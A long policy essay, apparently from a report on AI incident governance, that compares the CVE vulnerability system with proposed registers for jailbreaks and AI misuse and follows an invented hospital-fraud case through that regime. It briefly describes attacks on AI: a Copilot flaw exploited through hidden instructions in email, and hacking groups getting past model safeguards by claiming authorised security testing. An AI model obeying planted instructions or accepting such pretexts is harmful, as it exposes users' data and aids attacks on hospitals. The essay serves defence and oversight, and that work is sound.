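1. The researcher tells the company privately. This is coordinated disclosure: the party that can fix a flaw hears first, and the public hears after a fix or an agreed delay.
2. A CVE Numbering Authority reserves an identifier. Several hundred organisations have this role, and most are software makers that number flaws in their own products. MITRE and a few others cover the rest.
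3. The company prepares a fix under embargo, which means that everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until an agreed date.
4. The company releases the fix, and the numbering authority publishes a record that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions.
5. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score and product data that scanning software can read.

Finders usually decide how long the embargo lasts. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University publishes after 45 days by default, whether or not the maker has a fix. Google's Project Zero gives makers 90 days, and usually waits another 30 after a fix so that users can install it. Without a deadline, a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for years.

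When a flaw affects many makers, a coordinator has to get them all to prepare fixes for the same date. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reported in September that CISA is moving its coordination work to a new platform, VINCE-NT.

Publication also alerts attackers. CVE-2026-1731 was a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found without human help. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. An administrator that week had to match a government alert, a vendor's patch and a scanner's warning very quickly, which takes seconds when all three carry the same CVE number.

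*CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) argues that if rival numbering systems replaced the CVE register, defenders would have to translate between them, and those with the fewest staff would suffer most. Software makers would also lose a way to measure which coding mistakes recur. AI safety researchers have no equivalent count of jailbreaks.

### The funding scare of April 2025

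On 15 April 2025 MITRE wrote to the CVE Board, which advises on the programme, to warn that its federal contract was about to expire. A board member recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract late that night, hours before it was due to lapse. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension ran for 11 months, to 16 March 2026.

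As Leiserson and colleagues point out, the US government had been the only funder of CVE, a service used worldwide, for its entire existence. The episode exposed this reliance on one funder, but the register never went offline, so we can't tell from it how much damage an outage would do.

Some board members then announced a non-profit that could take over the register, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). CISA replied that the register needs "a neutral steward" and that CISA was the right one. That is a difficult claim for a US agency to make to foreign governments, particularly after it nearly let the contract lapse.

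CVE's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CVE has become a protected line in CISA's budget. But neither outsiders nor the programme's advisers can confirm the terms. Minutes from the CVE Board (2026) record that in January a member asked again to see MITRE's contract and the secretariat said it couldn't provide it. The same minutes record an assurance to members that there was no "funding cliff" in March.

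Congress may define CISA's role in the CVE programme by law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal in June to do this through the annual defence bill. Such a law would make it harder for an official to drop the programme by accident, but the register would still depend on one government.

### The backlog and the flood of AI-found flaws

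The NVD fell behind in early 2024 and has not caught up. NIST (2026) says its staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. Submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and flaws in critical software. It moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

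NIST is probably right to prioritise some records over others. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, out of tens of thousands disclosed, so treating every record alike would waste most of the effort. But NIST admits that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and a town that depends on an obscure billing program may find that nobody has analysed the flaw that affects it.

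AI has made the workload much heavier this year. Greig reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September, and experts projected 96,000 for the year. At August's pace, the total would pass 100,000. The backlog began two years before this surge, so AI didn't create the problem.

AI also produces reports of flaws that don't exist. In late July 2026 someone published dozens of advisories in a new online repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. The NVD rated the SQLite flaws critical and CISA agreed. Berger (2026) checked them for the security firm JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*. The cited code was either missing from the versions said to be affected or unrelated to the supposed flaw, and the sample attacks didn't crash anything. According to Constantin (2026), in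 *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 entries were made up, including one with the maximum severity score of 10. Berger gives detailed evidence only for the SQLite entries and presents the conclusion about the rest as a belief.

MITRE rejected the whole batch of CVE reports on 31 July. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, a message to a security mailing list, Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) explained that the reports got in because MITRE and most other authorities that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software work on an "honor system". They often lack the money or equipment to reproduce the flaws reported to them.

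SQLite's developers could prevent a repeat by becoming a numbering authority for their own product. When someone suggested this on the SQLite User Forum (2026), SQLite's author, Richard Hipp, answered, "I think I have enough process in my life already". Distributed authority works well for a company like Microsoft, which has staff to do the paperwork, but much less well for a handful of people whose code runs on billions of devices.

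Genuine records vary in quality too. In September, CISA published a plan to improve them. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objects that the plan ignores the biggest problem: a growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. A scanner can't match such a record to the programs on a computer. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck says that many of the plan's suggested measures of success could be calculated today but aren't public.

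Some authorities also put several flaws under one number, so a company that has fixed one of them can't easily say so. Minutes of a September meeting of the CVE Board (2026) show members planning to change "should" to "must" in the rule against this and to draft penalties, up to removal from the programme. After 27 years, the register still had no formal way to escalate action against an authority that ignored its rules.

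### Other registers

The CVE register's near-collapse made alternatives more urgent. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own database in May 2025. An EU directive from 2022 had already required the database, though a summary of CSO Online's article presents it as a response to the near-collapse. Luxembourg's computer emergency team, CIRCL, started a decentralised system called GCVE, in which each approved organisation issues numbers under its own prefix without requesting a block from a central office. Leiserson and colleagues propose a Global Vulnerability Catalog that several governments, companies and charities would fund and govern together.

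| Register | Who is in charge | Who issues numbers | What would happen if US funding stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CISA, through MITRE | MITRE and the numbering authorities | The central service could close |
| European database | ENISA | ENISA adds its own numbers, but builds on CVE's | It would keep its copies and lose its main source of new records |
| GCVE | CIRCL coordinates | Each approved organisation, independently | Numbering would continue |
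| Global Vulnerability Catalog (proposal) | A board drawn from governments, industry and others | One shared catalogue, starting from CVE's data | Other funders could keep it going |

GCVE is the hardest of the four to shut down, but two organisations can unknowingly give the same flaw different numbers, and defenders then have to work out that the two entries match. The European database avoids most of that confusion by relying on CVE, but this makes it less of a backup than it seems. The catalogue is the best design of the four in principle because it would keep one set of numbers and spread the cost, but it depends on an agreement about who pays and who votes that governments haven't reached.

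### The MS-ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns American state and local governments about cyberattacks, also relied heavily on CISA but, unlike the CVE register, got no reprieve. In 2025 CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the MS-ISAC, and offered grants, free tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). The MS-ISAC has since had to charge for membership.

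The non-profit warned that the cuts would leave local governments open to foreign attackers. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and public data don't show whether attacks succeeded more often afterwards. But the governments it serves would struggle to replace it. In a 2024 survey, 80 percent of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

One likely reason for the different outcomes is that CVE's users include the world's largest software companies, which raised the alarm within hours. Small towns have less influence, and independent safety researchers have even less, so a service that exists mainly for those researchers would be easy to cut.

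In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI to help governments find and fix security flaws. The help may be very good, but relying on a lab for an AI misuse register would be worse than relying on CISA, because some entries would record the lab's own failures.

### Jailbreaks and misuse campaigns

The CVE register already covers some AI flaws. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a weakness in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The flaw fitted the register easily because one company made the product and could fix it.

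A jailbreak that works on many models is less tidy, and a misuse campaign hardly resembles a software flaw at all.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak | Misuse campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it? | Usually the maker | Each lab, for its own models; nobody can recall open-weight copies | Often no one; labs can ban accounts and police can make arrests |
| Can an outsider reproduce it? | Yes, with the right version | Often, though a model may refuse one time and comply the next | No |
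| Does it change? | No, until someone changes the code | It may stop working whenever a lab updates its model | Yes, because the people behind it adapt |
| Does the record describe people? | Rarely | Rarely, if the prompt is separated from the account | Almost always |

Security companies have tracked hacking groups for decades without agreeing on what to call them. One Russian group is known as APT29, Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard. Each company sees different parts of a group's activity and can't be sure it is tracking the same group as a competitor. Microsoft and CrowdStrike only began publishing a joint list of matching names in 2025. AI labs will have the same difficulty naming campaigns, because one group may use several models and many groups may share one reseller's account.

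### Who reports AI incidents now

Several projects already collect reports of AI failures. MITRE started an AI incident sharing scheme in 2024 under ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, and MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership of the group that receives the anonymised data. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, ATLAS accepts incidents involving any company's system and coordinates with other organisations, but it requires 15 fields, doesn't take anonymous reports and has no route to public disclosure. That might reassure a lab, but the scheme doesn't serve the main purpose of a public register, because researchers outside the group can't look up a case.

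The AI Incident Database is public and numbers every incident. It accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so misuse qualifies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) analysed the 657 incidents it held in May 2024. Seven submitters had filed just over 70 percent of them, and the most active had filed 149.

One of the seven "submitters" is the label "anonymous", with 96 incidents, which may cover many people, and another is AIAAIC, a rival database. Four named individuals still supplied about half the total, and none of the seven was an AI lab. The entries rely heavily on newspapers, led by the *Guardian* with 143 reports. Submitting is voluntary and brings the submitter no benefit. The counts are more than two years old, and AI incidents have received much more news coverage since.

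The database is therefore a good index of what journalists have found. It will usually miss a case that a lab noticed and handled quietly, and its totals reflect press attention as much as how often AI causes harm. Tesla was the most common deployer in the 2024 data, at 6 percent of incidents, compared with 3 percent for OpenAI, but this does not mean that people misused ChatGPT less than they misused Tesla's cars.

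The records don't combine well either. AIAAIC listed 905 incidents on the same date, but Agarwal and Nene found only six fields that both databases shared. AIAAIC also includes controversies that wouldn't meet a strict definition of an incident, such as a company training a model on competitors' images. A shared form like FLARE-AI could make new reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which reports describe the same event.

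### What to copy and what to avoid

Identifiers are the easiest part of CVE to copy. A record for a jailbreak could include a number, the date of the report, a general description, the models tested and whether each has a fix, without including the prompt. CVE already publishes numbers without details during an embargo, and for a jailbreak that helps with a pathogen, the details could stay private permanently. Researchers could still use the records to estimate how often models share weaknesses and how long fixes take, figures that the Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish.

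Campaigns should have a separate series of numbers, used only to link reports. The register would have to let people merge or split cases as they learn more, and it should leave out names and account details. Each case could list the numbers of the jailbreaks involved. A researcher who knew that five unrelated groups had used the same jailbreak would have good evidence that it mattered.

The CVE register's distributed authority is worth copying, but with an independent check. Labs know their own models best and could number most jailbreaks themselves, but a lab that wants to look safe has a reason to dismiss reports. An independent body should hear appeals, number jailbreaks that affect several companies, and do the paperwork for small developers so they don't end up in SQLite's position. It should also test reports before accepting them. This is often easier than with software, because anyone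 with access to the model can run a prompt 20 times and record how often it works. Dangerous prompts, however, would need a vetted tester and the lab's permission.

Embargo deadlines suit jailbreaks if the register limits what it publishes when they expire. A lab can change a model on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything, so 30 days might be enough where software makers get 90. If the lab hasn't fixed the jailbreak by then, the register would publish that it exists and remains unfixed, but would include the wording only if the possible harm was small. This would put pressure on the lab without showing attackers how to use the jailbreak. A misuse campaign has no fix to wait for, so its record should stay private only while disclosure would spoil an investigation or endanger someone, and a named official should have to renew the delay.

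The obvious things to avoid are a single sponsor and a contract that the register's own board can't read. Several governments could each pay a share small enough for the others to cover for a year if it were lost. Labs could also contribute, through a fund that doesn't let them choose what it pays for.

The AI register should also do little beyond issuing numbers. When the NVD fell behind, CVE numbers kept appearing because a different organisation issued them. A register that also tried to estimate how much each model had helped an attacker would need far more staff and evidence, and would probably build up a backlog. The SQLite entries also show how much authority an official score can give to an untested claim. Researchers with access to the logs can estimate the model's contribution separately and cite the register's number.

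## One incident followed through a possible regime

Suppose a lab finds a group using its model to prepare fraud and break-ins against hospitals. This section follows that invented case through a regime that combines the parts examined so far, to see where the regime would fail. All names, numbers and dates are illustrative, and nobody has run a regime like this.

The crime is realistic. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, the security firm CrowdStrike found four groups using Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models for attacks between May and August. One targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. The groups often got past the models' safeguards by claiming the work was authorised security testing.

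The invented group does the same with a model made by Lab A. On day 0, an investigator at the lab confirms that 14 accounts belong to the group. The group has used the model for three weeks to write fake invoices addressed to hospital staff and to search hospital networks for valuable data. It has targeted nine hospitals and broken into two of them.

Four bodies deal with the case besides the labs and hospitals:

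- **The exchange** passes cases between labs. The labs pay for its analysts but don't control them, and an independent committee decides which researchers get access.
- **The authority** is a government office that receives legally required notices and can investigate. It waives fines for failures that a lab reports promptly, unless managers ignored warnings.
- **The agency** is an intelligence service that compares banned accounts with what it knows.
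- **The register** gives jailbreaks and misuse campaigns public numbers.

### From day 0 to day 180

The labels in the table come from the Traffic Light Protocol.

| Day | Who decides | What leaves the lab | Label | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lab A's head of investigations | The fake invoices, the domains behind them and advice to reset passwords | AMBER+STRICT, with permission to tell security contractors | The nine hospitals |
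| 1 | Nobody, because the law requires it | A short first notice | AMBER+STRICT | The authority |
| 2 | Lab A, under the exchange's rules | Account details, indicators and the jailbreak | AMBER+STRICT | Investigators at rival labs |
| 2 | Lab A | Indicators and a description of the fraud | GREEN | Other hospitals, through the health sector's ISAC |
| 3 | A Lab A employee with a security clearance | Details of the 14 banned accounts | RED | A named team at the agency |
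| 9 | Rival labs | Their test results and any matching accounts | AMBER+STRICT | The exchange and Lab A |
| 10 | The agency | Nothing; the agency sends back what it knows | GREEN for the unclassified part | Labs, hospitals, the authority and vetted researchers |
| 30 | The register's staff | A general description of the jailbreak and whether each lab has fixed it | CLEAR | The public |
| 45 | The exchange's committee | A test set based on the jailbreak; the transcripts stay in a secure room | AMBER+STRICT for the test set, a contract for the room | Two teams of vetted researchers |
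| 90 | Lab A, after the hospitals and the authority have checked the text | A threat report | CLEAR | The public |
| 180 | The researchers and the authority | The researchers' findings and an account of how the authority handled the case | CLEAR | The public |

Lab A warns the hospitals first because they can still prevent harm. It bans the accounts the same day because the group is already inside two hospitals' networks and a delay could endanger patients, though the agency might have preferred to keep watching the group. The permission to tell contractors matters because a small hospital may have no security staff of its own.

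The law requires a notice whenever someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets substantial help attacking critical infrastructure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. An incident that threatens patients should have a deadline close to 24 hours.

Lab A will not understand the case after one day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) offers a form on which the lab marks its answers as known, estimated or unknown. On day 1, Lab A can write that it knows the model version, estimates when the misuse began and doesn't know whether anyone has been hurt. The form also has a case number, assigned by the authority, that links this first notice to the follow-up and final reports.

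Rival labs have a week to test the jailbreak but only a day to search for matching accounts, because labs delete old records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation. A rival with the same policy that hadn't noticed the group would start losing the group's earliest conversations around day 9. When a lab finds a match, it has to preserve the records immediately.

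The agency receives details only of the accounts that Lab A has banned in this case. It needs a court order or similar legal authority to ask about anyone else. The agency tells the police about the crime, and the police can request the account details through the usual legal process.

Researchers wait until day 45 to give labs time to fix the jailbreak. The two teams work separately. They can also ask Lab A to run their code on conversations that its monitors didn't flag, to see whether other people used the same trick. Lab A can ask them to cut private or dangerous details before publishing, but the committee decides. The agency has no veto, because the researchers have seen nothing secret.

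### One record, six versions

Lab A keeps one record of the case and removes different fields for each audience. Ezell and colleagues recommend much the same split. Under their proposal, the incident report would include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the model's tools, while the developer would keep the complete logs for investigators who request them.

| Field | Rival labs | Hospitals | Authority | Agency | Vetted researchers | Public |
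|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case number and dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, settings and tools | Yes | Removed | Yes | Removed | Yes | Version only |
| Account details | Yes | Removed | Removed | Yes | Pseudonyms | Removed |
| Transcripts | Removed | Only the invoices sent to them | Redacted extracts | Removed | Both sides, without names | Removed |
| Jailbreak wording | Yes | Removed | Yes | Removed | Yes | Removed |
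| Domains and file hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From day 90 |
| Hospitals' names | Removed | Their own | Yes | Yes | Codes | Removed |
| Description of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate of the model's help | Yes | Removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the agency knows | Unclassified part | Unclassified part | Unclassified part | All of it | Unclassified part | Unclassified part, from day 90 |

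Every version would leave out patients' data, including any stolen medical records the group pasted into the model, because nobody needs to read them to understand the attack.

Researchers can't repeat the attack without the same version of the model. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators may need that version, running under the same conditions, to reconstruct what happened. Labs replace models often, so Lab A has to keep the old one available in the secure room until at least day 180.

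### What the agency adds

Lab A's investigators think the model helped the group get into both hospitals. The group sent staff fake invoices written by the model and got into the networks soon afterwards. It probably used the invoices to trick someone into giving up a password.

The agency, however, has been reading the messages of a criminal who sells stolen passwords. They show that the group bought working passwords for both hospitals before it opened any account with Lab A. The model helped the group search the networks but not break into them.

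The agency writes a secret report with an unclassified tear line: "The group had working passwords for two hospitals before it used the model." The sentence doesn't mention the seller or the messages. On day 10 a cleared employee at Lab A reads the full report, and the exchange adds the tear line to the case record. The agency marks the tear line GREEN and defines the community to include vetted researchers, so they can read it on day 45 without security clearances. From day 90 they can also quote it.

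That sentence could reverse a research finding. If the model had obtained the passwords, the case would suggest that people with little skill can now break into hospitals. CrowdStrike warned in October that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). With the tear line, the researchers would count this case as weaker evidence for that warning than Lab A's records suggest it is.

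### Three things that could go wrong

Hersman recommends testing any new centre with tabletop exercises, in which officials and lab staff talk through an invented crisis. They can use the hospital case as the scenario, with a different failure each time.

**A rival lab sends nothing back.** By day 9 every lab except Lab B has answered. Each member agreed when it joined that the exchange's analysts could try jailbreaks on its public model, so they run the prompt on Lab B's model 20 times and give the result to the register. The exchange also withholds its analysis of Lab B's own cases until Lab B answers. It keeps sending Lab B warnings, because stopping them would mainly hurt the next victims.

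This takes staff time, and the analysts can show only that the jailbreak works on Lab B's model, not whether the group had accounts there. Only the authority can demand that Lab B search its records, and it may do so too late to recover the oldest conversations. Lab B might also leave the exchange.

Nobody can send anything back if the group moves to an open-weight model on its own computers. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had all left their AI systems exposed on the open web. The exchange should therefore accept cases from hospitals and security firms as well as labs.

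**The agency classifies the key finding.** It refuses to write a tear line because the group might guess from it that someone had read the seller's messages. The exchange can appeal to an independent reviewer, who has 30 days to decide. Until then, the case record shows that the agency is withholding information about how the group got in. This notice lets the researchers know that their estimate is provisional, but it also reveals a little about what the agency knows.

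The exchange can also learn part of the answer without the agency, by asking the victims when an intruder first logged in and whether the password was valid. It asks this in every case, so asking doesn't reveal that the agency knows anything. At one hospital, the first login came before the first fake invoice, so the password can't have come from the invoices. At the other, the login came two days after the first invoice, and the researchers can't tell whether the invoices were the source.

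If the reviewer sides with the agency, the researchers have to publish a range instead of a single figure. Hersman also recommends "time-driven downgrading", which lowers a document's classification on a set date. This could let the researchers correct their estimate later, but lawmakers may have acted on it by then. Asking every victim also takes up hospitals' time during an emergency, so the exchange should ask only for those two facts at first.

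**Lab A's lawyers try to block release.** They expect both hospitals to sue, so they tell the investigators to send nothing more. They can't stop the first notice or the hospital warnings, because the law requires both. For the rest, they have ten days to name each field they object to and explain why. The lab still sends the fields they don't object to, and the exchange's committee rules on the objections.

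The law also keeps the lab's written analysis out of court, but not its transcripts and logs. This protection puts the hospitals at a disadvantage, because they may never see the lab's frankest account of its own mistakes. The lawyers could still make that account so bland that it's useless, though researchers with access to the logs would have a fair chance of noticing.

This failure is the hardest to fix without new legislation. An exchange could adopt the rules on jailbreak tests by contract, and an agency could choose to write better tear lines. But if sharing with researchers stays voluntary, a nervous legal department can cancel the sharing planned for day 45.

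### How the five views would change the design

People who want to keep evidence among AI companies would stop sharing details after day 9, once the labs have fixed the jailbreak and banned the accounts. They would still warn the hospitals. This regime would be cheaper and have fewer leaks, but Lab A might never learn that it was wrong about the passwords.

Supporters of a government hub want the exchange's analysts to work alongside the agency's. The agency might then share the fact about the passwords on day 2 instead of day 10. But labs would have to trust the government with far more of their records, and they may be unwilling to do so after the events of June and October 2026.

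Those who favour a legal duty would make it cover the exchange between labs as well as the first notice, and would let the authority order fixes. Lab B could then face a fine for staying silent, but Lab A would have a stronger reason to define its incidents narrowly.

Advocates of independent access would bring researchers in around day 10, while Lab A's staff still remember their decisions, and let the researchers choose which cases to study. That would produce better research, but the researchers would be reading a working jailbreak before every lab had fixed it.

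People who want less sharing would object most to day 3. They would require a court order before the agency received any account details, because one of the 14 accounts might belong to someone whose login the group had stolen. They might also let researchers run code on the transcripts but not read them. Requiring a court order seems reasonable when nobody is in immediate danger. Barring researchers from reading the transcripts would do more damage, since they need to see how the group used its story about security testing to fool the model.

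### What to build first

A regime with this many parts wouldn't start all at once. Gekker and colleagues give some guidance on the order in their July 2026 agenda, where the high rankings for information sharing combine three projects that experts scored separately.

Government intelligence for AI labs scored 46.75 for importance, second to a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI, at 46.89. An organisation for sharing information, such as an ISAC for AI, came seventh with 37.89. Protocols for reporting incidents scored 32.50 and missed the top ten. But they scored 0.59 for cost-effectiveness, well above government intelligence at 0.14 and the information-sharing organisation at 0.08. They ranked seventh on that measure, or sixth in the published list, which leaves out one project.

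These numbers are less precise than they look. At most 14 people scored each project for importance, on a scale from one to five. The researchers then converted the scores so that a four counted as 10 points and a five as 100. If one person had given the sharing organisation a five instead of a four, its average would have risen by at least six points, enough to move it from seventh place to fourth. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the researchers multiplied the effort required by one more than the number of existing projects, then divided importance by the result. A new sharing organisation therefore scores lower if others are already working on one.

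Still, the gap in cost-effectiveness is large enough to suggest starting with the common form, the deadlines and the case numbers. Labs could use these through the Frontier Model Forum before anyone set up a new exchange. The agency's replies could come next, since the experts rated them highly and disagreed about them less than about most projects.

Gekker and colleagues list several ways to organise sharing, including an ISAC for AI, government-run forums, an industry-run consortium, or a mixture of public and private bodies. The hospital regime is a mixture. They think a single professional organisation would work much better than separate projects, which is a reason not to leave the exchange until last. They suggest collecting datasets of real incidents for research, but neither of their top-ten lists includes giving independent researchers access to misuse evidence. The rankings therefore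 don't help to decide whether giving researchers access on day 45 is worth the drawbacks.

### How to tell whether it works

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident reporting by five criteria. The first four are an official channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and a formal way to share information. A government could meet all four without ever handling a case. The fifth is more demanding because it requires officials to have published records of receiving, handling or reporting specific incidents. The authority's account on day 180 would meet it, but readers would also need to know whether the warnings helped anyone.

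| Measure | In the hospital case | How someone could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | Hours from the group's first misuse to each hospital's warning | Start the clock when the lab notices |
| Warnings acted on | Share of warned hospitals that reset passwords or blocked the domains within a day | Warn only about the most obvious attacks |
| Answers from rivals | Share of labs that test the jailbreak within a week | Run a careless test |
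| Replies from the agency | Share of cases that get a usable unclassified answer within ten days | Send something vague |
| Findings reproduced | Share of researchers' findings that a second team confirms from the same records | Allow access only to simple cases |

Lab A's response time depends on when the clock starts. If the lab warned the hospitals six hours after confirming the misuse, it responded quickly. But the group had already been active for three weeks, so the warning came 21 days and six hours after the group started. The exchange should publish both figures, because a lab can improve the first by hiring more investigators but the second only by detecting misuse sooner.

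The share of warnings acted on is also incomplete by itself, because it leaves out any hospital that the group attacked and Lab A missed. If seven of the nine hospitals reset their passwords within a day, the share is 78 percent, however many others the group attacked. On day 90, the exchange could ask the health sector's ISAC whether other hospitals had found the same domains in their records, and publish the number of them that never got a warning.

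Everyone would have to count cases the same way. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeated failures are one incident or many as an open problem. Lab A could accurately report one incident, nine targets or 14 accounts. The exchange could count one campaign and report the number of hospitals separately.

Researchers care most about the reproduction test. Both teams would use the same transcripts and the same older model version to estimate how long the group's work would have taken without the model. If one team estimates two weeks and the other two days, policymakers shouldn't rely on either figure, or on Lab A's.
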